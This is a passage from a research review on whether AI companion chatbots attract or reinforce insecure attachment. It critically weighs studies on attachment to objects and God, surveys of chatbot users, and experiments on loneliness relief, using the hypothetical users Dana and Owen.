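The best experiments on insecurity itself are about attachment to objects. Keefer (2011), in *Attachment to Objects as a Compensatory Strategy*, proposed that people cling to their possessions when the people close to them seem unreliable, because a possession cannot decide to leave. Keefer recruited 99 people online and randomly assigned them to write about three occasions when either someone close to them or a stranger had helped them or let them down. Participants then rated statements such as "I turn to my belongings for many things, including comfort and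 reassurance."

The average scores for attachment to belongings were:

| Participants wrote about | Person was reliable | Person was unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Someone close | 2.66 | 3.16 |
| A stranger | 2.65 | 2.41 |

Only writing about being let down by someone close raised the score, by about half a standard deviation compared with writing about that person's help. The effect is moderate, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had about 25 people, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in twenty if the writing made no difference.

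In a second experiment, Keefer had 48 people write either about being let down by someone close or about letting themselves down. This is a better comparison, since both topics are personal and unpleasant. Attachment to belongings was again higher among those who wrote about others (3.17 against 2.51). Their attachment anxiety (3.58 against 2.80) and avoidance (3.52 against 2.70) were also higher.

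Keefer concluded that the reminder made people cling to objects by making them more anxious, and that avoidance was not responsible. But the plausible range for the effect through anxiety was 0.02 to 0.50, and for the effect through avoidance it was −0.02 to 0.45. The first range just excludes zero and the second just includes it, so the data barely distinguish the two. Keefer's pilot study of 50 students supports the distinction better, because anxiety predicted attachment to objects and avoidance did not. *The Role of Mobile Attachment* (Park, 2019) found the same for attachment to mobile phones among 231 people.

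In the third study of *Attachment to objects as compensation for close others' perceived unreliability* (2012), Keefer, Landau and colleagues took a belonging away from participants. Those who had just recalled being let down showed more separation distress without it. This is firmer evidence than ratings of belongings in general, because participants in the earlier experiments could have had anything in mind, and Keefer points out that most of them were sitting at a computer.

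Comfort from objects need not be harmful. In Keefer's *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base*, reminding people of a valued object kept a threat from reducing their willingness to explore. Keefer and Rothschild (2021), in *Attachment Anxiety Mitigates the Well-Being Costs of Object Attachment*, surveyed 394 people and collected diaries from 413. People more attached to objects generally had poorer well-being, but this link disappeared or reversed among those who felt insecure about other people. The diaries also showed that the same person tended to feel better at times of stronger attachment to objects. A survey that only compares people with one another can therefore miss a day-to-day benefit.

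### God as a substitute and as a mirror

*Attachment and coping in psychosis in relation to spiritual figures* describes two competing hypotheses from research on religion about how attachment affects people's relationship with God. The compensation hypothesis is that insecure people turn to God for the security that others did not give them. The correspondence hypothesis is that people relate to God much as they learned to relate to their parents, so secure people find comfort in him and insecure people have trouble trusting him.

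The evidence for compensation comes mostly from people who lack a relationship or are in a crisis. Keefer describes a study by Pehr Granqvist and Berit Hagekull in which single Swedish students were more religious and felt closer to God than students in relationships, even after the researchers controlled for attachment style. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Granqvist and Lee Kirkpatrick found that people who reported sudden religious conversions were less secure with others.

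Yet people who turn to God don't necessarily feel safe with him. Mikulincer and Shaver (2020), in *Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood*, review evidence that insecure people are more likely to seek refuge in God during personal crises or illness, but less likely to see him as loving. The two hypotheses are therefore compatible, because one concerns when people turn to God and the other concerns what they expect from him. An anxious person like Dana might pray every night of a bad month and still worry that God is tired of her.

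In a 2025 study of people with brain injuries, *Attachment style and its impact on connection to God*, those with a more dismissing (avoidant) style also reported a weaker connection to God on all three measures (correlations of −0.23 to −0.29). The preoccupied style, which is high in anxiety, had small positive correlations (0.08 to 0.16), none statistically significant. Anxiety thus seems to predict attachment to God less consistently than it predicts attachment to television characters.

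### Did any of these bonds change attachment style?

None of this work shows that a one-sided bond changed anyone's attachment style. Most of the surveys measured people once, and the experiments on objects and television recorded only immediate reactions. Keefer speculated that finding security in objects might help people risk trusting others again, and recommended following people over time to test this.

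Keefer's second experiment shows how easily a researcher could mistake a passing mood for a change in attachment. The attachment questionnaire is supposed to measure a lasting trait, but a few minutes of writing about disappointments left one group about 0.8 points more anxious than the other. With 48 participants, the true gap could be much smaller. Still, if Dana filled in the questionnaire right after complaining to a companion app about her boyfriend, her score might reflect the complaint more than any effect of the app.

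Mikulincer and Shaver also have a theoretical reason to expect little change. A partner can contradict an insecure person's pessimistic working model by doing something unexpected, such as staying calm during an argument. They argue that a symbolic figure cannot do this because it only reflects the believer's own expectations. Believers would dispute this description of God, but it fits a character in a finished series quite well.

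The promising exceptions they review all involve a counselor or group members who can respond. Pastoral counseling and psychotherapy with a spiritual element can lead people to see God more positively and function better. In cohesive groups, anxious members are less inclined to expect the worst of the group. One study found that anxious students who joined a support group before starting college had adjusted better six months later, but better adjustment is a different outcome from lower attachment anxiety.

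### How far the analogy reaches

Attachment anxiety usually predicts a stronger one-sided bond, and avoidance predicts a weaker one or none. If AI companions follow the same pattern, users like Dana will become more attached to them than users like Owen, the avoidant man who lost his job. But the correlations are modest, and chatbots differ from television characters and belongings in ways that could strengthen the pattern or disrupt it.

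The most important difference is that a chatbot replies. If Dana types that the chatbot must be sick of her, it can tell her that it isn't, which no television character can do. By Mikulincer and Shaver's reasoning, this gives it a chance to contradict her expectations. That chance is limited because the model bases its answer on her account of events, whereas a friend who had met her boyfriend might tell her she was being unfair.

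Like chatbots, pets respond to people. People who are insecure with others tend to be insecure with their pets too, and Mikulincer and Shaver report that a pet's presence calmed owners physically only if they had a secure bond with it. A chatbot might do better because it expresses warmth in words. An anxious owner can worry when a cat leaves the room, but "I'm glad you wrote" is harder to misread.

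People who are anxious about their relationships may also see a chatbot as more human than others do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes a study in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness of how much people attributed human traits to gadgets. Participants did this less after writing about someone close to them than after writing about an acquaintance. However, the study used a questionnaire about gadgets, so its findings may not apply to nightly conversations with a chatbot.

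Keefer notes that attachment normally requires one particular figure, while many possessions are replaceable. Any copy of a missing X-Men comic, for example, will complete a collection. An AI companion that remembers Dana's landlord and her quarrels is harder to replace, so earlier research on objects may understate both the comfort she could get from it and the distress of losing it.

A chatbot can also ask for things, and this weakens the comparison with objects most. Keefer thought objects attract anxious people because they can be controlled and have no will of their own, and suggested that humanlike objects might threaten someone who is currently anxious about people. If the app tells Dana that it misses her, it appeals to her care in the way De Freitas describes, and she has one more relationship in which she could disappoint someone. The experiments on belongings are a better guide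 to a chatbot that waits for her to write than to relationship-seeking AI, which acts as if it wants a bond.

Such a request might give Owen a reason to delete the app. But the older studies are a poor guide to how he would start using it, because a television character can't give practical help, such as explaining severance pay. An avoidant person who doesn't want a bond could still open a chatbot every day for that kind of help, and researchers who asked about favorite characters couldn't observe what might follow.

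## Surveys and interviews on who bonds with AI

Television characters and belongings appeal most to anxious people, which suggests that someone like Dana will bond with a chatbot more readily than an avoidant man like Owen. Several research teams have tested this by giving chatbot users an attachment questionnaire and asking how they feel about the AI. Anxious users report stronger bonds. The results for avoidant users are harder to interpret, partly because questions about closeness don't cover other reasons to confide in a chatbot. Nearly all of these studies questioned people only once, so they are much better evidence of who bonds with AI than of how the bond affects people.

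### Young ChatGPT users

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies. They recruited people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks, and 168 of them completed both the ECR and a survey about their experiences with ChatGPT. Three statements measured emotional engagement: personal struggles are easier to share with ChatGPT than with people, discussing personal matters with it brings relief, and the user feels understood. About 39% found ChatGPT easier to confide in than people.

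| Experience with ChatGPT | Link with anxiety | Link with avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | 0.43 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Trust that its information is accurate | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Feeling more capable because of it | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| Writing, learning or communicating differently because of it | 0.19 | 0.03 (not significant) |

These numbers are standardized coefficients, so 0.43 means that people one standard deviation above average in anxiety scored, on average, 0.43 standard deviations higher on emotional engagement than people of average anxiety with the same age, gender, avoidance and frequency of use. That is a fairly large difference for a personality measure. Avoidance was unrelated to emotional engagement, but avoidant people trusted ChatGPT less and felt they gained less from it.

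Anxious users also seemed more willing to act on what ChatGPT told them, which is partly why Wang and colleagues want designers to treat them as a vulnerable group. An anxious user who asks whether her boyfriend's silence means he is losing interest may be quicker than most to believe the answer. But the questions were about factual accuracy, writing and learning, and people who trust a chatbot on those may not trust it about relationships.

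The researchers also list increased dependence among their findings for anxious users, but their data don't support this. Their only question about dependence was whether people worried about relying on ChatGPT too heavily for tasks, and the answers had no significant link with either attachment score.

Among the 105 participants whose chat histories were usable, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT had a correlation of only 0.05 with attachment anxiety and 0.08 with avoidance. With a sample of that size, the true correlation with anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.24, so a weak link remains possible. The study also excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT, so it could not have detected whether insecure people are more likely to take it up in the first place.

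Wang and colleagues ran a word-counting program over 19,930 messages and found that users who were more anxious used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31) and more words like "I" and "me" (0.28). They analyzed only messages of fewer than 20 words to keep out pasted homework, but this would also have excluded longer personal messages, such as an account of a breakup.

The researchers then read 100 messages from ten highly anxious people and 100 from ten highly avoidant people. Both groups mostly wanted help with homework and technical problems (59% and 77% of messages). Self-expression made up 13% of the anxious group's messages and 7% of the avoidant group's, a gap of six messages that one user could account for. But the percentages may understate how much more the anxious users confided. One of them asked, "Can you please love me?", while the avoidant group's examples of self-expression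 are requests for pictures and a list of hobbies. Unfortunately, the researchers left out 12 people who scored high on both scales, and such people were the most involved in stories in Silver and Slater's research on fiction.

### Attachment anxiety and problematic use

In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Heng and Zhang studied use of conversational AI (CAI) that people struggle to control and that harms their daily lives. They surveyed 504 Chinese adults, with an average age of 22.5, in the spring of 2024. Participants rated statements such as "I tried to reduce my use of CAI but was unsuccessful."

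In Heng and Zhang's survey, attachment anxiety had a correlation of 0.475 with problematic use of the AI and 0.502 with emotional attachment to it. The average problematic-use score was only 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people did not report serious trouble. The survey can't show whether avoidant people have similar problems because it did not measure avoidance.

The link also depended on how human the AI seemed to people. The researchers measured this tendency with statements such as "I think AI is alive." Among people who scored one standard deviation above average, more anxious users reported more problematic use (a coefficient of 0.171). Among those one standard deviation below, anxiety made almost no difference (0.006). This fits the older finding that anxious people attribute more human traits to gadgets. It also suggests that anxious users who think of a chatbot as software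 are at less risk than those who think of it as humanlike.

Heng and Zhang propose that anxious people become emotionally attached to the AI and that this attachment then leads to problematic use. Their data fit this, but they would also fit the possibility that people who can't stop using a chatbot come to feel attached to it. Emotional attachment and problematic use had a correlation of 0.80, so high that the two questionnaires may largely be measuring the same thing.

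In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults recruited from online communities for AI companion users in China. They asked how well the companion met users' basic psychological needs, such as feeling accepted, capable and free to express themselves during conversations. Users whose needs were better met reported more emotional dependence, and this link was stronger among people high in attachment anxiety.

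The difference was modest. Among users of average anxiety, a user one standard deviation more satisfied with the companion than another would score about 0.31 standard deviations higher on dependence. The gap would be about 0.39 among users one standard deviation more anxious than average, and about 0.22 among those one standard deviation less anxious. So feeling accepted by a companion is somewhat more strongly associated with dependence in someone like Dana than in a secure user.

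This result is tentative, partly because it comes from an exploratory check on an analysis of loneliness. The two analyses gave almost the same figures in the full sample, but when Liu and colleagues restricted the loneliness analysis to the five named companion apps, the effect shrank and was no longer significant. They did not report the same test for attachment anxiety.

Liu and colleagues also found a much weaker direct link between anxiety and dependence than Heng and Zhang did, with an estimated correlation of only about 0.2. The samples may explain the gap. Heng and Zhang surveyed users of conversational AI in general, while Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had already joined a companion community. Secure people who join such a community probably have another strong reason to like AI companions, so its secure and anxious members may be more alike than secure and anxious people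 elsewhere. The questionnaires differ too. One of the six statements Liu and colleagues use to measure dependence is that the companion really understands the user, which a person can believe without depending on it.

### A scale for anxiety and avoidance toward AI

These researchers all measured attachment to people and asked separate questions about AI. In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) instead built a questionnaire that applies the two attachment dimensions to the chatbot itself. They started with 20 statements, many adapted from questionnaires about partners and pets, and kept the seven that grouped cleanly in a pilot with 63 people.

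Four statements measure anxiety toward AI, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." The other three measure avoidance, such as "I prefer not to be too close to AI." Respondents rate each from 1 to 7. People have little reason to fear that a chatbot will leave them, so the anxiety statements are about wanting affection from it and doubting that it gives enough.

In the main study, 242 Chinese adults also completed a version of the ECR about people in general. Anxiety toward people and anxiety toward AI had a correlation of just 0.17, and the two kinds of avoidance had a correlation of 0.00. Suppose Dana took part and scored 5.5 on anxiety toward people, about one standard deviation above the sample's average. Her expected score for anxiety toward AI would be about 2.5, slightly above the average of 2.26. Knowing how avoidant Owen is with people would not help us predict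 his avoidance toward AI.

The avoidance result is not so surprising, because people can avoid closeness with AI without being uneasy about closeness with people. A securely attached, happily married woman might well prefer not to be too close to AI because she sees it as a tool. Someone who worries about privacy would also give a high rating to "I don't feel comfortable opening up to AI."

A rise in anxiety toward AI would not show that someone had become more anxious about people, so a test of reinforcement still has to measure attachment style. Yang and Oshio's scale is also somewhat less stable than the ECR. Over a month, scores on each half had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.80 or more for the short form of the ECR.

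Yang and Oshio also found that neither kind of insecurity toward people was related to how often participants used AI (correlations of −0.04 and 0.01), which agrees with Wang and colleagues' message counts. However, people who were anxious or avoidant with others had a slightly more negative attitude toward AI, whereas Wang's anxious participants trusted ChatGPT more. The questions differed, because Yang and Oshio asked about AI as a whole and Wang and colleagues asked about the accuracy of a product their participants already used heavily. Even so, the negative attitudes are a reason not to assume that anxious people are simply fond of AI.

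### What interviews add

Interviews suggest that Owen does have an emotional use for a chatbot, although the surveys might suggest he doesn't. Lin and Hou interviewed seven undergraduates for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026). All seven were in a relationship and used ChatGPT at least two or three times a week. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture of the two.

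A securely attached student used ChatGPT to organize thoughts but "wouldn't replace conversations with her with conversations with an AI." Avoidant students used it to get through strong feelings without showing them to a partner. One said the AI might be a crutch "so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being." Students also liked that they couldn't hurt the AI's feelings, which makes sense for people who, according to Lin and Hou, felt like a burden to their partners.

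This is the best evidence so far for the worry that a chatbot might keep Owen from calling his sister. It may also explain why Wang and colleagues found no link between avoidance and emotional engagement. An avoidant person might confide in ChatGPT because it doesn't feel like a relationship, and would then have little reason to agree that the chatbot understands them.

Lin and Hou's evidence is only a handful of quotations. Students chose their own attachment style from four descriptions before being asked about AI, so someone who had just chosen "avoidant" may have shaped their answers to fit. None of the seven called themselves anxious. A student who keeps things from a partner while using ChatGPT may have kept just as much to themselves before ChatGPT existed.

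Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users, who had much closer ties to an AI. They concluded that people in distress who lack human company can become attached to a chatbot if its replies make them feel supported and secure. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* (2026) describes how these users worked the app into their routines, at lunch or before bed, and sometimes talked to it for hours. Wang and colleagues cite Xie and Pentina as evidence that anxious people are more likely to bond with a chatbot. The interviews can't establish this because they included only people who already used Replika, not similar people who had tried it and lost interest.

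### Disclosure and small social networks

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. 237 of them also donated their chat histories, making it the largest study of people's actual conversations with a companion app. It didn't measure attachment style, but it is relevant to who turns to AI for company.

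People's stated reasons for using the app often didn't match how they used it. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words like "friend," "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot, and 92.9% of those who donated chats had at least one companionship conversation. Some of these conversations were role-play, where a love scene between fictional characters doesn't necessarily mean that the user is in love.

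Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI in general. They think people often receive emotional support from AI without looking for it and then come to prefer it, contrary to the usual picture of a lonely user who deliberately seeks comfort from a companion app. If they are right, surveys about why people use chatbots will miss many of those who rely on them for emotional support.

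Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. Those whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average were about three percentage points more likely to do so. People with small networks were also more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots. Single people, however, were slightly less likely than others to name companionship as their main purpose.

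People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, by roughly half a standard deviation (a coefficient of −0.48). The gap was wider among people who used it intensively and among those who disclosed more, although disclosure in human friendships usually goes along with feeling better. Intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, so the amount of use is not the problem by itself.

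The researchers also tested whether using chatbots for companionship changes the link between a small social network and low well-being. Among people who use them this way, the link should be weaker if chatbots make up for a lack of friends and stronger if they make isolation worse. The researchers found no evidence of either.

Stanford HAI's article on the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further. It quotes Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI." A survey that questions people only once can't show that they feel lonelier than before. Someone who has just lost a friend might confide in Character.AI and feel as bad as they would have without it.

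Having few close friends is not the same as being insecurely attached. A person could have many friends and lie awake worrying about each friendship, or have few because they prefer it.

### Is it really attachment?

De Freitas combines findings from different studies to claim that AI companion users show all four markers of attachment. Evidence that some users seek closeness and that others grieve when an app changes doesn't establish that any single user shows all four.

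Yang and Oshio did ask the same people about several functions. In a pilot study, they gave 56 Chinese adults six questions about whether AI was among those they turned to. These were the answers:

| Function | Question, in short | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Most like to spend time with | 23% |
| Seeking closeness | Don't like to be away from | 45% |
| Safe haven | Want to be with when upset | 20% |
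| Safe haven | Count on for advice | 75% |
| Secure base | Would tell first about an achievement | 16% |
| Secure base | Can always count on | 39% |

Yang and Oshio reported that 77% of participants used AI as a safe haven, but they counted a function as present if someone said yes to either of its two questions. Nearly all of the 77% comes from people who ask AI for advice, which people also do with a search engine. Only 20% wanted to turn to AI when upset.

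Yang and Oshio also reported that 75% used AI as a secure base, which can't be right. Nine people said yes to one secure-base question and 22 to the other, so at most 31 of 56 (55%) said yes to either. The questions were also not ideal, because telling someone good news first is rather different from daring to take a job abroad because they are there. So the secure base still has the weakest support. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025), an announcement of Yang and Oshio's work, cautions that the findings don't mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

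Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 review of 12 studies, as reported in Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026). They compared what researchers had measured with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. They accept that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but found that the studies did not demonstrate either attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. In their view, researchers often use "attachment" to mean something closer to friendly company or a sense that someone is there.

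This criticism is fair and applies to several of the surveys above. But the review's 12 studies are not a complete collection, because the records of the original search were lost. Some are also about robots or older chatbots with scripted replies. If a person doesn't become attached to one of those, that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a companion that remembers a year of conversations.

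De Freitas and the two reviewers, Impram and Szabo, disagree less than it appears, because De Freitas asks whether users show signs of attachment and the reviewers ask whether anyone has demonstrated the whole pattern. Length of use may also matter, since romantic bonds took about two years on average to acquire the functions of attachment, and 86% of Liu and colleagues' participants had used a companion for a year or less. Bonds with AI companions may develop faster because people can talk to them every night, but nobody has measured this.

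Addiction is harder to separate from attachment than strict definitions suggest, because they share some signs. Anxiety when a partner is unreachable counts as separation distress, while Liu and colleagues count irritability or anxiety when the companion is unavailable toward dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. That might mean good relationships with Replika are dangerous, or only that people miss what they value. Neglecting friends or work and failing to cut back are better evidence of emotional dependence, since healthy attachment doesn't normally involve either.

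Owen could become more avoidant toward people even if he never thought of the chatbot as more than software, so the label matters less for reinforcement than one might expect.

### Why one survey cannot separate selection from reinforcement

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 adults, half of whom use an AI companion. Attachment anxiety averages 4.2 among users and 3.4 among non-users. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between using a companion and attachment anxiety is 0.40, the same as the correlation Wang and colleagues found between anxiety and emotional engagement.

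It is tempting to conclude that the companions made people anxious. But here are three histories that would all produce this survey:

| History | Users a year ago | Users now | Non-users a year ago | Non-users now | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious people chose companions, which had no effect | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Companions made average people anxious | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
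| Very anxious people chose companions, which helped them | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

The researcher sees only the two "now" columns, which are identical in every row. In the last history, the companions helped their users, yet users are still more anxious than non-users in the survey.

Rearranging the definition of reinforcement makes the problem plain:

gap between the groups now = gap between them before + reinforcement

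A single survey measures only the left side of the equation, the 0.8. The gap before is selection, the difference that already existed between people who would take up a companion and people who wouldn't. Both numbers on the right side remain unknown, and surveying 100,000 people would only estimate the 0.8 more precisely.

Statistical controls help only if the researcher has measured the right things. Wang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and frequency of use, and Heng and Zhang for sex, age and education, but none of these would show whether someone had recently divorced. How people answer questionnaires can also create correlations, because someone in a low mood may agree with gloomy statements about both partners and chatbots.

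Length of use doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively, and suggest that use may lead to more use. But people who find the app dull stop using it, so the long-term users in the survey would be enthusiasts even if nobody's use had increased. Selection can therefore happen after people sign up, which seems likely if, as Shi and colleagues argue, many start getting emotional support from AI without planning to.

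In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 publications on engagement with and dependence on conversational AI, 22 of which reported first-hand evidence about users. Yan rated 16 of those 22 as weak evidence about causation and the other six as moderate. Insecure attachment appeared only as a correlate of AI use or dependence measured at the same time. Yan classified the studies alone, so another reader might classify a study or two differently, but that would hardly change the overall picture.

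Selection probably still explains most of the correlation. Attachment style is fairly stable, and most of the people in these surveys had decades of experience with other people and a few years at most with chatbots. Among the new parents that Arriaga and colleagues followed, average anxiety changed by about 0.3 points in two years, during one of the biggest upheavals in adult life. It would be surprising if a companion app raised anxiety by 0.8 points in one year. A smaller effect is quite possible, though. If the companions had added 0.1 points to an existing gap of 0.7, millions of users would be slightly more anxious because of them, and the survey would still show the same 0.8 gap.

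## Experiments on loneliness relief and growing attachment to AI

Random assignment solves the selection problem that makes the surveys hard to interpret, because people who get a chatbot and people who don't differ at the start only by chance. Several experiments have used this design, lasting from fifteen minutes to four weeks. They measured loneliness, mood, social life or attachment to the AI, but did not test whether anyone's attachment style changed. Their results therefore bear on whether a chatbot comforts people, how long the comfort lasts and whether a bond forms, but not, strictly, on whether it reinforces insecure attachment.

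### Fifteen minutes of company

The best-known evidence of relief comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, the researchers paid online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Participants reported how lonely they felt before and after, using statements such as "I feel left out." Some chatted with Jessie, a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3. Some of these participants knew that Jessie was an AI, while the researchers told others that it was a person.

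| How people spent 15 minutes | People analyzed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and more than participants had expected. People who did nothing became lonelier, but it is easy to do better than sitting alone in silence, so YouTube is a better comparison. Loneliness fell by 3 points among YouTube users, which could be chance, and by nearly 7 points among chatbot users. The two groups had 54 and 37 people, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot did better.

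The largest drop in loneliness came from the chatbot that people took for a person, but this result is the least trustworthy. Only 37% of the people who talked to the disguised chatbot believed it was human, and the researchers excluded everyone else. A conversation that goes well is more likely to pass for a human one, so they probably kept the best conversations. They also moved people into this group if no human partner turned up within a minute, so the assignment was not entirely random.

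The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question. The results were similar when they included them.

### Does the relief add up over a week?

A year later, De Freitas and colleagues gave Jessie a newer model, GPT-4, and a memory of earlier conversations. One group talked to it for 15 minutes a day for a week, and 314 people finished. A comparison group, in which 362 people finished, answered the loneliness questions once a day without talking to Jessie.

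Jessie's users felt less lonely after every daily session. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, and the drop was particularly sharp on the first day. On most days they were also less lonely after the conversation than the comparison group.

But the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. Jessie's users averaged 36.6 when they came back, about as lonely as the comparison group, who had never talked to it and scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and the gap between them did not grow. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that answering questions every day may itself have felt like a check-in.

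If Dana had been in this study, all seven nights might have gone like the one when the app calmed her down by 2:10. She would have felt better each time, but she would have been about as lonely as before when she opened the app the next evening.

The comparison group also spent only 1.4 minutes a day on the study, while the chatbot group spent about 20, so some of the relief could have come from having something to do. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes an additional check in which distraction and talking about oneself did not fully explain the effect. Its phrase "momentary reductions" in loneliness describes the effect better than its title does.

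### Feeling heard

To test what makes these conversations help, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people talk to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. One, named Jessie, was caring. Another was a general assistant that helped with anything but was formal and unemotional. The third could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar.

Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the formal assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited chatbot. People also felt more heard by Jessie, which scored 71 out of 100 on questions such as whether it put itself in their shoes, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In a statistical model, feeling heard explained more of the difference in relief than how competent the chatbot seemed.

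The experiment is good evidence that a caring manner provides more relief, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's manner. The evidence about feeling heard is weaker because participants rated it after the conversation, and those who had just cheered up may have rated the chatbot's listening more generously.

De Freitas counts this relief as evidence that companions serve as a safe haven, one of the four markers of attachment. That goes a bit far, since the participants talked to Jessie because a researcher paid them to, not because they were upset. The experiments show that a companion could comfort someone who sought it out, but the marker also requires that people seek it out when upset.

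Arriaga and colleagues found a similar pattern in new parents. Reassurance was associated with lower anxiety at the time but did not predict a later decline in anxiety.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left their old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day. Another group texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

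404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes an experiment in which students texted another student, texted a chatbot named Sam, or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about nine percent. Those who texted Sam were as lonely at the end as those who kept a journal.

Students did report less negative mood right after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, which agrees with the earlier experiments. De Freitas and colleagues asked people minutes after a conversation how lonely they felt, whereas Li's team gave participants a loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15. A chatbot can improve someone's mood for a while without affecting how lonely they are in general.

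Li's team also read the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can also look after someone, which Sam's selflessness may have made harder.

A simpler explanation is that students in the human group made a friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. Loneliness questionnaires cover things like lacking companionship, and a student who has just met someone on campus can truthfully answer differently. Each pair had also met briefly in the laboratory, which may have helped. Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for AI companions. A companion could let its users look after it, as some already do, but it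 can't meet them in person.

The students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial may be weak evidence about people with nobody to text. Elizabeth Dunn, who led the research with Li, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Longer use might also make a difference. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which Replika users were less lonely after one, three and five months than a comparison group with access to counseling and mental health events.

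### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Unlike the trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which everyone used ChatGPT, this study had a comparison group that spent the same time on an activity without AI. The games were a good choice because they also involve typing alone on a screen and offer something new every day.

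Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about things like friendships and belonging) or reported effects on their relationships. But with about 78 people per group, the study would probably have missed an effect smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The results make large changes to people's social lives unlikely but can't rule out modest ones.

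Replika users did want company more than the word-game players after one week and after two (1.95 against 1.46 after the first week, on a scale from 1 to 5), but the gap had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the statements, such as "I want or need company right now," did not specify whose company, so Replika may have made people more eager to see their friends or only more eager to use Replika.

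People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships (0.52), mostly for the better. Loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike Replika seemed. This fits the earlier finding that attachment anxiety is a better predictor than loneliness of seeing gadgets as humanlike, because an anxious person may badly want closeness without lacking company.

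Replika may therefore affect people's social lives because they see it as humanlike. The evidence is thin because the researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as more humanlike. Word-game players who attributed more of a mind to their games also reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33). Wordle is unlikely to have changed their friendships, so some people probably agree more readily with unusual statements. Perceived humanlikeness was also unrelated to scores on the social health questionnaire.

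Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing the word game. Of the 65 Replika users who replied, 14 (22%) had, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). Few students in Li's trial kept talking to Sam either. Most people given a companion by a researcher don't seem to find it hard to give up.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

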